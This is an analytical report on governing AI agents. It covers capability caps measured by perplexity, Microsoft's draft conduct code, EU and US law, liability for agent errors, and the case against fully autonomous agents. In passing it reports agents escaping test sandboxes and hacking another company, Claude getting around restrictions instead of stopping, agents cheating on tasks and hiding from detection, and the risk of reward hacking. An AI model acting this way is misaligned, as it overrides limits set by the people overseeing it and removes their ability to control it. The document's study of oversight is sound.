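On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree to limit how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that AI should give people more power over their lives, which is a reason both to keep building it and to limit it. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control, and they think every leading developer should be willing to promise the same.

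*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the limits would work. They could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman want the limits to be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind. They say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" in September, after an agent escaped an isolated test environment.

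The proposal does not set a level for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or include a penalty for breaking it. In a commentary on the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair so far, since a company cannot break a limit that has no number. But OpenAI has suggested a way to measure a limit.

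### Perplexity as the yardstick

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for the measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Perplexity measures how well the model does this on text it has not seen before. It is roughly the average number of equally likely options the model is choosing between.

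Suppose a model reads "Please pay the invoice", and gives the four words that actually appear probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. An ideal code would use fewer bits for likely words and more for surprising ones: here 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits. That makes 8 bits for four words, or an average of 2. The perplexity is

2² = 4

so the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model would give the right words higher probabilities, use fewer bits and have a lower perplexity. For this reason, Pachocki treats prediction and compression as the same skill. Researchers often report the average itself, which they call the loss, instead of the perplexity. Lower is better for both.

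Pachocki thinks that most of a modern model's abilities rest on this one skill, and that the many other techniques mainly make use of it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives some support for this view. It reports that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, and that loss has remained useful as a measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

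A limit on perplexity also has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because it would reflect the efficiency gains that developers keep making. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, far fewer than outsiders had estimated. A limit on computing power based on those estimates would have been much too loose.

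Comparing perplexity between companies is harder. In the example above, the model used 8 bits for four words. If it divided the same text into eight smaller pieces, it would average 1 bit per piece and have a perplexity of 2, although its predictions had not improved. Counting bits per character would solve that problem, but companies would still have to test their models on the same text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that training methods and data also affect the scores. He nevertheless considers perplexity highly useful, at first for comparing successive models from the same company.

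A score is also a poor guide to what a model will be able to do. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who pointed out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Any threshold companies choose in advance will therefore be partly a guess.

### Kaplan's reply

On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed Pachocki's figures, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss would make a poor basis for a limit because it measures only the first stage of training. Much of an agent's skill comes from the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards the model for good results. This teaches it to do things like write code and solve scientific problems.

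OpenAI's models illustrate the gap. Kaplan compared their losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. According to Faisal, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

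Kaplan concluded that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A good loss shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but a mediocre loss does not show that it is safe. This is a serious flaw in using loss as a safety limit, because the limit is supposed to rule out models that are too capable.

A limit could also lead developers to train smaller models in the first stage and compensate with more reinforcement learning. That has its own alignment problems, because a model may learn to get the reward by the wrong means. Developers could also use the time to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit rose.

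Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Reasoning models that anyone can download and that have the same perplexity have improved about 52% as fast as the best such models overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the same is true of the leading companies. If it is, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could well be smaller, because companies under a cap would also have more reason to improve everything else.

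Kaplan's examples refute a limit based on loss alone, but he describes Pachocki's proposal as limits based on "loss and other measurements". Loss can also give an early warning, because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. A company can get a benchmark score only after it has built the model, when it already has strong reasons to use it.

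Kaplan would instead combine three measures, according to Faisal: a score for the finished model, such as the Epoch index; tests of whether it can evade safety monitors; and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. These measures would be more informative than perplexity but harder to agree on, because benchmarks become less useful over time and there is no established way to measure the speedup in research. Despite their dispute, both companies want the limits to depend on whether people can still monitor the models. The sensible course is to use loss as an early signal and Kaplan's tests to decide whether a company may go ahead.

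### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that would limit how its models behave rather than how capable they become. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

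This addresses the problem Anthropic found in most of its website incidents, where Claude got around a restriction instead of stopping. Under Microsoft's code, a purchasing agent that could not pay an invoice within its spending limit would have to report failure rather than split the payment in two. Writing such a rule is much easier than training a model to follow it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code also covers only Microsoft's own models, so it will become a shared commitment only if other developers adopt something similar.

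### Which promises would reach a purchasing agent

Most of these promises are about models, not what a company lets an agent do with them. The table shows how the promises apply to the agent that buys desk chairs.

| Promise | Who makes it | What it limits | Effect on the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledge, 2023 | Model developers | Release of models without testing, among other things | Indirect: testing may reveal problems with tool use |
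| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Model developers | Models with intolerable risks | Very little, since ordinary purchasing needs no such model |
| White House accord, 2026 | Five model developers and Nvidia | Weak internal controls, including those against unintended hacking | Indirect: the agent may be less likely to break into a supplier's system |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal | Model developers, if they agree | How capable models become | Almost none |
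| Kaplan's proposal | Model developers, if they agree | Capability, evasion of monitors, and acceleration of AI research | Little, though a model that cannot evade monitors is easier to supervise |
| Microsoft's draft code | Microsoft | How its models behave | Direct, if the agent uses a Microsoft model |
| AIUC's audit framework | Companies that choose an audit | Weak safeguards around agents | Direct |

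A limit on superintelligence would do almost nothing to protect the office manager, because a model well below any such limit can still send the company's money to a fraudster. The developers' proposals matter more for agents inside the AI companies. Faisal describes a related plan from Amodei, under which developers would wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. This would directly limit where a company may use its agents, but it would apply to only a few companies.

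Companies could help the office manager by making a fairly simple promise that no agent may send money to a new account until a person has checked that account against a record the agent cannot change. They could test this promise against their payment records without having to agree on how to measure intelligence. Six executives can sign an accord at one White House table, but it is harder to bind the many thousands of businesses that use agents, most of which will never negotiate with one another. A few large buyers, banks and insurers could bring the same condition to all of them by putting it in contracts that those businesses already have to sign.

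## The case for binding law and liability

A contract binds only the companies that sign it. If a shop's bank, insurer and largest customers make no demands about AI agents, the shop can give its agent access to every customer account and check nothing. The people the agent harms may have no contract with anyone involved. Supporters of binding law argue that it fills both gaps, because it applies to companies that would never volunteer to take care and allows courts to order compensation for people who have no contract. If every software company has to supervise its coding agents, none of them loses customers by doing so.

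Regulation sets duties before anything goes wrong, while liability makes somebody pay afterwards. Regulation is most useful where the harm would be too large for anyone to compensate, or spread so thinly that no victim would sue. Liability can cover mistakes that regulators did not foresee.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* takes the view that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model already cover them, but describes officials' thinking on agents as "only preliminary". The Act can also apply to companies outside Europe when people in the EU use their systems' output.

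What the Act requires depends mainly on the agent's job. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, matched common business agents to the rules they trigger. These are some of their results:

| The agent's job | Main EU rules |
|---|---|
| Answering customers and issuing refunds | Telling people that they are dealing with AI; data protection law |
| Screening job applications | The AI Act's full rules for high-risk systems; data protection law |
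| Processing invoices | Data protection law; the high-risk rules if the agent also judges people's creditworthiness |
| Repairing computer systems | Cyber-security laws, depending on the company and product; the high-risk rules if the agent helps run critical infrastructure |
| Suggesting diagnoses | The high-risk rules and medical device law |

The agent that orders desk chairs is not on the Act's high-risk list. The company that owns it must help its staff learn about AI, but the Act does not require the company to cap the agent's spending or approve its payments.

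Suppose instead that a hotel chain uses an agent to rank job applicants. The company that puts the agent on the market, which the Act calls the provider, must manage the agent's risks and design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under Article 14, the overseers must be able to understand the agent's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output, and stop it in a safe state.

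The hotel chain is the deployer. Its duties come from Article 26, which appears in full in the European Commission's *Article 26*. The chain must:

- follow the provider's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the agent, and suspend it and alert the authorities if it presents a risk;
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months;
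- tell applicants that the agent is helping to make decisions about them.

An employer must also inform its workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them.

The provider must either build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that nothing requires the deployer to carry out the specified measures. This reading seems too pessimistic. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", a phrase that makes little sense if deployers can ignore those measures.

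Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Article 14 works only if people can follow what an agent is doing and stop or reverse it in time. If an agent has already emailed 300 rejection letters, no one can unsend them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people should therefore do some of the oversight before the agent acts, and that planning for this could become one of the deployer's duties under Article 26.

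### Which duties apply now

The Act's high-risk duties for hiring and other listed uses were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July by amending the Act, partly because the technical standards companies need were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk duties now begin on December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as employment and education, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

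Even then, most systems already on the market will be exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. A hiring agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could remain exempt for some time. Makers update agents so often that many agents will probably lose this exemption, though regulators will have to decide whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

The transparency rules have applied since August 2, 2026. Systems on the market before that date had until December 2 to start marking the content they generate, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

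The rules for developers of general-purpose models also already apply. Developers of the most capable models, which pose what the Act calls systemic risk, have extra duties. A model's autonomy and use of tools can contribute to this classification. The duties are binding, and a recognised way to meet them is to follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A developer that follows the code must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It must test the model with tools attached, as an agent would use it. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must restrict the model or withhold it.

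This is the part of EU law most likely to catch a dangerous agent before any company can buy it. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the code lists the ability to evade human oversight as a source of risk while giving little guidance on how to address it. For example, the code does not discuss emergency stops.

The amendments also changed who enforces the Act. The EU's AI Office now has sole charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). National authorities remain responsible for the companies that use those systems. If the hotel chain rented its hiring agent from a model developer, the AI Office would supervise the developer and a national authority the hotel chain.

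### How "intended purpose" fits an open-ended agent

The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This suits an agent that only screens job applications, but not a general office assistant. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* gives the example of a document summariser that someone connects to hiring records and asks to rank the applicants. This new use may be high-risk even though the software is the same.

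*Mind The Gap* (2026) calls the Act's reliance on a fixed purpose its "foundational flaw", because an agent finds its own way to a goal and may take steps nobody programmed. It adds that the division between provider and deployer breaks down when an agent combines parts from several companies.

In May 2026, the European Commission tried to address some of this in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). If a provider presents its agent as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent counts as high-risk. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help if the advertising shows the agent sorting CVs. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), several agents whose outputs feed into one decision count as a single system, so a company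 cannot avoid the rules by splitting the work between them. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that a company cannot avoid them by adding a human reviewer either. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Nannini and colleagues explain that the maker of a general-purpose agent can either exclude high-risk uses, by contract and technical means, or build the agent to the strictest standard it might have to meet. Exclusion is much cheaper, so most makers will presumably choose it.

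That choice has consequences for their customers. A company that turns an ordinary assistant into a high-risk system legally becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendments, the original maker must then share its documentation, explain known failures and give the company access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A hotel manager who gives a general assistant a folder of job applications could therefore make the hotel chain responsible for a system that it did not build and cannot inspect. Putting the duty on whoever chose the use is reasonable, but many managers will not realise that their choice has legal consequences.

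Nannini and colleagues think providers can work with the Act if they first list everything the agent can do, all the systems and data it can reach, and everyone it affects. They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. This is arguably the right result for a system that decides who gets a job interview, though it may frustrate the makers of such agents.

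For most companies, the list of high-risk uses matters more than the definition of purpose. The list covers uses that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission can add new uses that meet the Act's conditions, but a use that risks only a fraudulent payment or a deleted customer database would not normally qualify, however well regulators interpret the agent's purpose.

### California, New York and Illinois

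Three American states have passed laws aimed at the largest model developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework, so developers can no longer drop a published safety promise without risking a penalty.

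New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law uses the same revenue threshold and also requires developers to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is similar but adds outside inspection. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits, which begin in 2028, are important because under the California law outsiders mostly learn what a developer chooses to write down.

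OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of both SB 53 and the European code. It covers severe harms, including a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Its definition of "loss of control" includes a model acting on its own in ways that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did the same. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but it decides what is acceptable and describes most of its risk levels for loss of control as exploratory, so the California law can hold the company to its standard without making that standard strict.

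None of these laws sets rules for how an ordinary company uses an agent. If the purchasing agent sends $9,000 to a fraudster, the loss is far too small to count as a catastrophe. The office manager may benefit indirectly if developers find dangerous behaviour sooner, but the company would have to recover the money through its bank, its insurer or a lawsuit.

### An agent cancels the wrong contract

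Suppose a customer asks her internet provider to move her service to a new flat. The provider's AI agent misreads the request and cancels her contract. She has no connection for two weeks and loses a discounted price, and the company deletes years of her personal email. She could consider several claims.

| Whom she might sue | On what ground | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The internet provider, which deployed the agent | Breach of contract, and perhaps negligence or consumer law | The contract may limit what she can recover |
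| The company that made the agent | Negligence or, in the EU, a defective product | She has no contract with it, and courts often refuse to award purely financial losses in negligence |
| The model developer | The same grounds | She has to link the error to the model, when the cause may have been the agent's instructions or tools |

She cannot sue the agent, which is not a legal person and owns nothing.

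Her best claim is against the internet provider. She usually has to prove only that the company failed to supply the service it had promised, not that anyone was careless. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, treat the legal validity of an agent's acts as one of the central questions for EU contract law. She should have a claim either way, because the company either failed to perform a contract that was still in force or, if the cancellation was valid, ended a contract it had no right to end.

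A company might try to blame its AI, much as Air Canada did after its website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. The decision does not bind other courts, but it is hard to see why they would let a company escape its contracts by automating its customer service.

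Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to everyone in the table, but it does not make any of them automatically liable. The customer still has to prove her claim, and a defendant can still argue that its conduct did not cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen the loss, or that somebody else was at fault. AB 316 adds little to her contract claim, but it should matter more to outsiders who sue for negligence, because a company could otherwise argue that nobody controlled the agent's decision.

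In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive could help the customer with a claim against the agent's maker. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly covers software, including AI. She would have to prove a defect, damage, and a link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and it can presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and her claim is likely to be right. The maker can also be liable for defects it introduces later through updates, which matters for agents because their makers change them often.

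Under the directive, though, individuals can claim only for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction of data that they do not use professionally. The customer could claim for her personal email, but not for the lost discount or the two weeks without service. A business in her position could not use the directive. The Commission planned a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025, so those claims still depend on each country's law.

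If the internet provider pays the customer, it may try to recover the money from the agent's maker. How much it gets back will depend on their contract, and software suppliers commonly cap what they owe, so much of the cost will stay with the company that deployed the agent. This is reasonable when that company could have required a person to approve cancellations. It is harder on a small company that had to accept the supplier's terms and could not test the agent properly.

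Liability is much less useful to the gym member who lost a place in a class, because suing would cost more than the class and the member might never find out that an agent was involved.

### The federal case against state rules

The Trump administration and other opponents of broad AI regulation argue that legislators cannot keep up with the technology. By the time a rule takes effect, it may describe systems that companies no longer build. The EU drafted its AI Act before agents were in wide use, and had to postpone the main duties before they began. California's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations may also be going out of date, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it.

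Opponents also worry that different rules in every state could protect the largest companies from competition, because Google can afford lawyers in fifty states and a start-up with six employees cannot. Finally, they argue that American rules could make the world less safe because the United States is in a race with China. If American developers have to wait for auditors and Chinese developers do not, China may end up with the strongest AI and the military and economic power that comes with it.

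In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and put some states' federal broadband money at risk. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) notes that California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state.

In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill in Congress that would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the override covers laws on AI development, so it seems aimed more at laws like SB 53 than at rules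 for companies that only use agents.

Trump's position softened a little in the autumn. In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on November 19, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

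ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were regulating AI more, six months after the order, and Illinois passed its audit law the following month. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has contested every federal attempt to override these laws since December 2025, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The group is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state law. But Congress can override state laws, so they would be much less secure if a bill like Obernolte and Trahan's passed.

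Supporters of regulation have a good answer to the argument about small companies, at least in the United States. The main duties in California and New York apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and OpenAI's single document for California and Europe suggests that similar laws don't have to create much extra paperwork. The argument is stronger in Europe. The 2026 amendments simplified some documentation for smaller providers, but a ten-person recruitment agency that uses a hiring agent will have the same basic duties under Article 26 as a hotel chain that uses one.

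The argument that rules quickly go out of date is strongest against fixed numbers and lists. Legislators can reduce the problem by letting regulators update these. The Commission, for example, can place a model under the systemic-risk rules because of its autonomy and tool use, even if it took relatively little computing power to train. Liability law depends much less on such details. If a company's AI agent cancels a contract, a court can decide whether the company broke it without knowing which model the agent used.

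China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, so its developers are regulated too. The comparison with China still matters for laws that could delay a new frontier model. The California and New York laws mostly require developers to publish their plans and report serious incidents, which should take them little time. The comparison is weakest as an argument against liability for ordinary business errors, since making an internet provider compensate a customer does not stop an American developer from training a better model.

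## The case against deploying fully autonomous agents

Most of the proposals so far would let a company run an agent without supervision if its safeguards were good enough. Some researchers think certain agents are too dangerous to run however good the safeguards are. Every automatic safeguard depends on somebody foreseeing what could go wrong. When nobody does, the last protection is a person who can stop the agent, and a fully autonomous agent runs without that person. These researchers take a firmer position than the six cyber-security agencies, which advise keeping agents to low-risk tasks until methods improve.

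### Five levels of autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue this position most directly in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. They rank systems by how much control the model has over what a program does next. The table applies their levels to buying desk chairs.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide | Example |
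|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Everything | It summarises a supplier's quote. |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths to follow | How each path works | It sends a request to the furniture team or the IT team. |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what details | What the tools do | It looks up the stock of chairs. |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | Which tools exist | It collects quotes, compares them and places an order. |
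| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, because it writes and runs new code | Nothing | It has no payment tool, so it writes a program to pay the supplier. |

At the first four levels, developers control the code the system can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for example. At the fifth level, the agent can write code that opens a route they never thought to block. Mitchell and colleagues therefore oppose systems "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints", but accept semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control.

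To reach this view, they collected claims about agents from advertising, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and sorted them under 14 values. They judged that more autonomy adds risk for nine of these values, including privacy, safety and security, and adds both risks and benefits for the other five, such as efficiency and equity. The sorting is careful, but it is based on opinions and examples rather than a count of accidents.

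The paper ends with a false alarm from 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations. People had time to compare warning systems and discover the error only because the computers could not respond on their own.

### An AI that predicts but does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, wants developers to build a different kind of AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) worry mainly about agents far more capable than today's. An agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and gains resources, so even one with a harmless goal might come to resist its operators. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio pointed to incidents that year in which agents had escaped containment to cheat on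 tasks and tried to avoid detection.

The alternative, called Scientist AI, has no goals in the world. One part generates theories that explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The office manager could use it to find out which supplier is likely to deliver late, but it would not order the chairs.

It could also check the actions of an agent that does order them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a check that compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it abstains, and blocks the action when

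log(odds of harm if it acts) − log(odds of harm if it abstains) > α

where α is a limit that people set in advance. Suppose the predictor puts the chance of fraud at 1% if a payment goes ahead and 0.1% if it does not. The odds are about ten times higher with the payment, and the natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3. A company with α set at 2 would block the payment, and one with α set at 3 would allow it.

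The predictor has to be honest for this to work. Developers would train it only to explain a fixed body of data, and would never reward it for what happens after somebody uses its answers. The data would also record most text as "someone claimed this" rather than as fact, so that the predictor learns to explain people's goals without adopting them. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically hides danger. The proof does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and they have specified the labelling of the data only as a list of requirements. The work has money behind it: Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

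Even a finished Scientist AI would not settle whether to deploy agents. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes installing a software patch while the predictor forecasts the consequences. The predictor may be a better guard rail, but the system still includes an agent, and the paper also recommends independent verification and operational controls. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that someone could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and feeding back the results.

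### The call for red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an open letter of September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that no AI may cross, with strong enforcement. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reported more than 200 signatories at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates. The campaign now lists over 300, among them Bengio, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. More than 90 organisations have also signed, including the Chinese developer Z.ai. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have not, although some of their employees signed as individuals.

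Two of the campaign's example red lines come close to a ban on autonomous agents. One would prohibit AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The other, the "termination principle", would prohibit systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control. The letter does not ask for a ban on autonomous agents, however, and the campaign endorses no particular red line.

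Governments have taken partial steps toward oversight. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), the campaign's organisers asked that month for limits on AI that improves itself. On November 9, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, signed the Paris Call, which promises a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

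Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the signatories promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but set no shared limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. CeSIA, a French safety group that helps run the red lines campaign, complained that the declaration is too weak.

### The argument, premise by premise

Mitchell and colleagues supply the first three premises below, and Bengio and colleagues the fourth.

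1. The more control people hand to an agent, the greater the risk to people.
2. Guard rails cannot remove the extra risk at the top level, because an agent that writes and runs its own code can do things that nobody designed them to stop.
3. Semi-autonomous agents can provide nearly all of the benefits.
4. If a harm could be extreme and nobody knows how likely it is, people should not run the risk until they understand it.

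Therefore, nobody should deploy fully autonomous agents.

The first premise leaves out what the agent can reach. A rough formula separates the two:

expected loss = actions × chance of a harmful action × share that supervision misses × average cost

Suppose a closely supervised agent makes 1,000 payments a month and gets 0.5% of them wrong. Its supervisor misses a tenth of the errors, and each missed error costs $2,000. The company's expected loss is 1,000 × 0.005 × 0.1 × $2,000 = $1,000 a month. Without the supervisor, it would be $10,000. A fully autonomous agent in a sealed test environment has an expected loss of zero, even though nobody catches its errors, because it can't affect anything real. The supervised agent is therefore more dangerous. The risk comes from what an agent can access and whether its actions can be reversed, and autonomy multiplies that risk.

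This reasoning assumes that the agent stays inside its sealed environment. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test environment in July 2026 and hacked another company. The company was Hugging Face, where Mitchell and her co-authors had written their warning. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) quotes Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor who thinks OpenAI relied too much on a judgement it made at the start of the test. A long task can create new risks as the agent gains capabilities, so he would reassess the risks after each change.

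An agent's access is therefore not always what its owner intended, and a capable agent that is free to write code is the most likely to extend it. The first premise holds best at the fifth level. At lower levels, a company learns more about its risk by asking what an agent can pay, delete or publish than by asking how autonomous it is. Bengio and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting the range of possible actions as one component of agency, along with intelligence and the pursuit of goals.

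The second premise is too strong. An operating system can restrict code written by an agent just as it restricts any other program, and a bank's daily cap on payments applies no matter who wrote the payment software. But the premise does not require every guard rail to fail. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that nobody can list all the sequences of actions a flexible agent might take, and that most companies cannot afford to test even a reasonable share of them. A company may therefore have guard rails that work but no good way to know that they do.

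Mitchell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, but their appendix lists one, the complete automation of complex processes. This is an advantage for a company that wants software repaired at 3 a.m. The claim that there is no clear benefit is more plausible for purchasing, where waiting until morning for approval usually does little harm.

The fourth premise applies to the most capable models, and perhaps to agents that run power stations, but not to ordinary purchasing, where a company can estimate its losses from past payments and insure against them.

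The argument therefore makes a good case against agents that nobody can stop, that can do irreversible damage on their own, or that can extend their own reach, but it does not justify a ban on autonomy as such.

### Three limits that an auditor could check

Neither Mitchell and colleagues nor the red lines campaign gives companies a rule with numbers in it. Their concerns could become three such rules, though the exact figures are open to argument:

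1. A named person on duty must be able to stop an agent, and everything it has started, within 60 seconds, using a control that the agent cannot alter.
2. An agent may not pay an account that the company has never paid before, or permanently delete data, until a person has approved that particular payment or deletion.
3. An agent may run code it has written only where a person has listed in advance the files and network addresses that the code can reach. The agent may not change the list.

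An auditor could check the first limit by asking the person on duty on a random night to stop the agent, then searching the logs for anything it did after the minute was up. Under this limit, a programmer could not leave a coding agent running overnight with nobody on call. Stability Solutions, whose agents run around the clock, would need somebody awake to stop them. The limit would not have helped the gym member whose place an agent cancelled, because a cancellation takes far less than a minute.

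For the second, the auditor would compare the bank's records with the approvals. The purchasing agent could still pay its usual suppliers but could not pay a new one without approval. Terminal 3's payroll agent could pay existing staff, but someone would have to approve the first payment to each new employee. The false police tip would still have got through because it was neither a payment nor a deletion. Extending the limit to every message sent outside the company would catch it, but would also stop a customer service agent from answering customers on its own.

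The third limit is the closest to the line Mitchell and colleagues draw. It would forbid a coding agent to run its programs on an engineer's laptop with the engineer's logins and an open internet connection. Claude Code's auto mode would break the rule there, because a classifier rather than a person decides which new connections to allow. The same agent could write and run any amount of code in a closed workspace. To check the limit, an auditor could run a test program in the workspace that tries to reach an address outside the list of allowed addresses. The test could miss a hole, so a company should also keep valuable logins out of the workspace.

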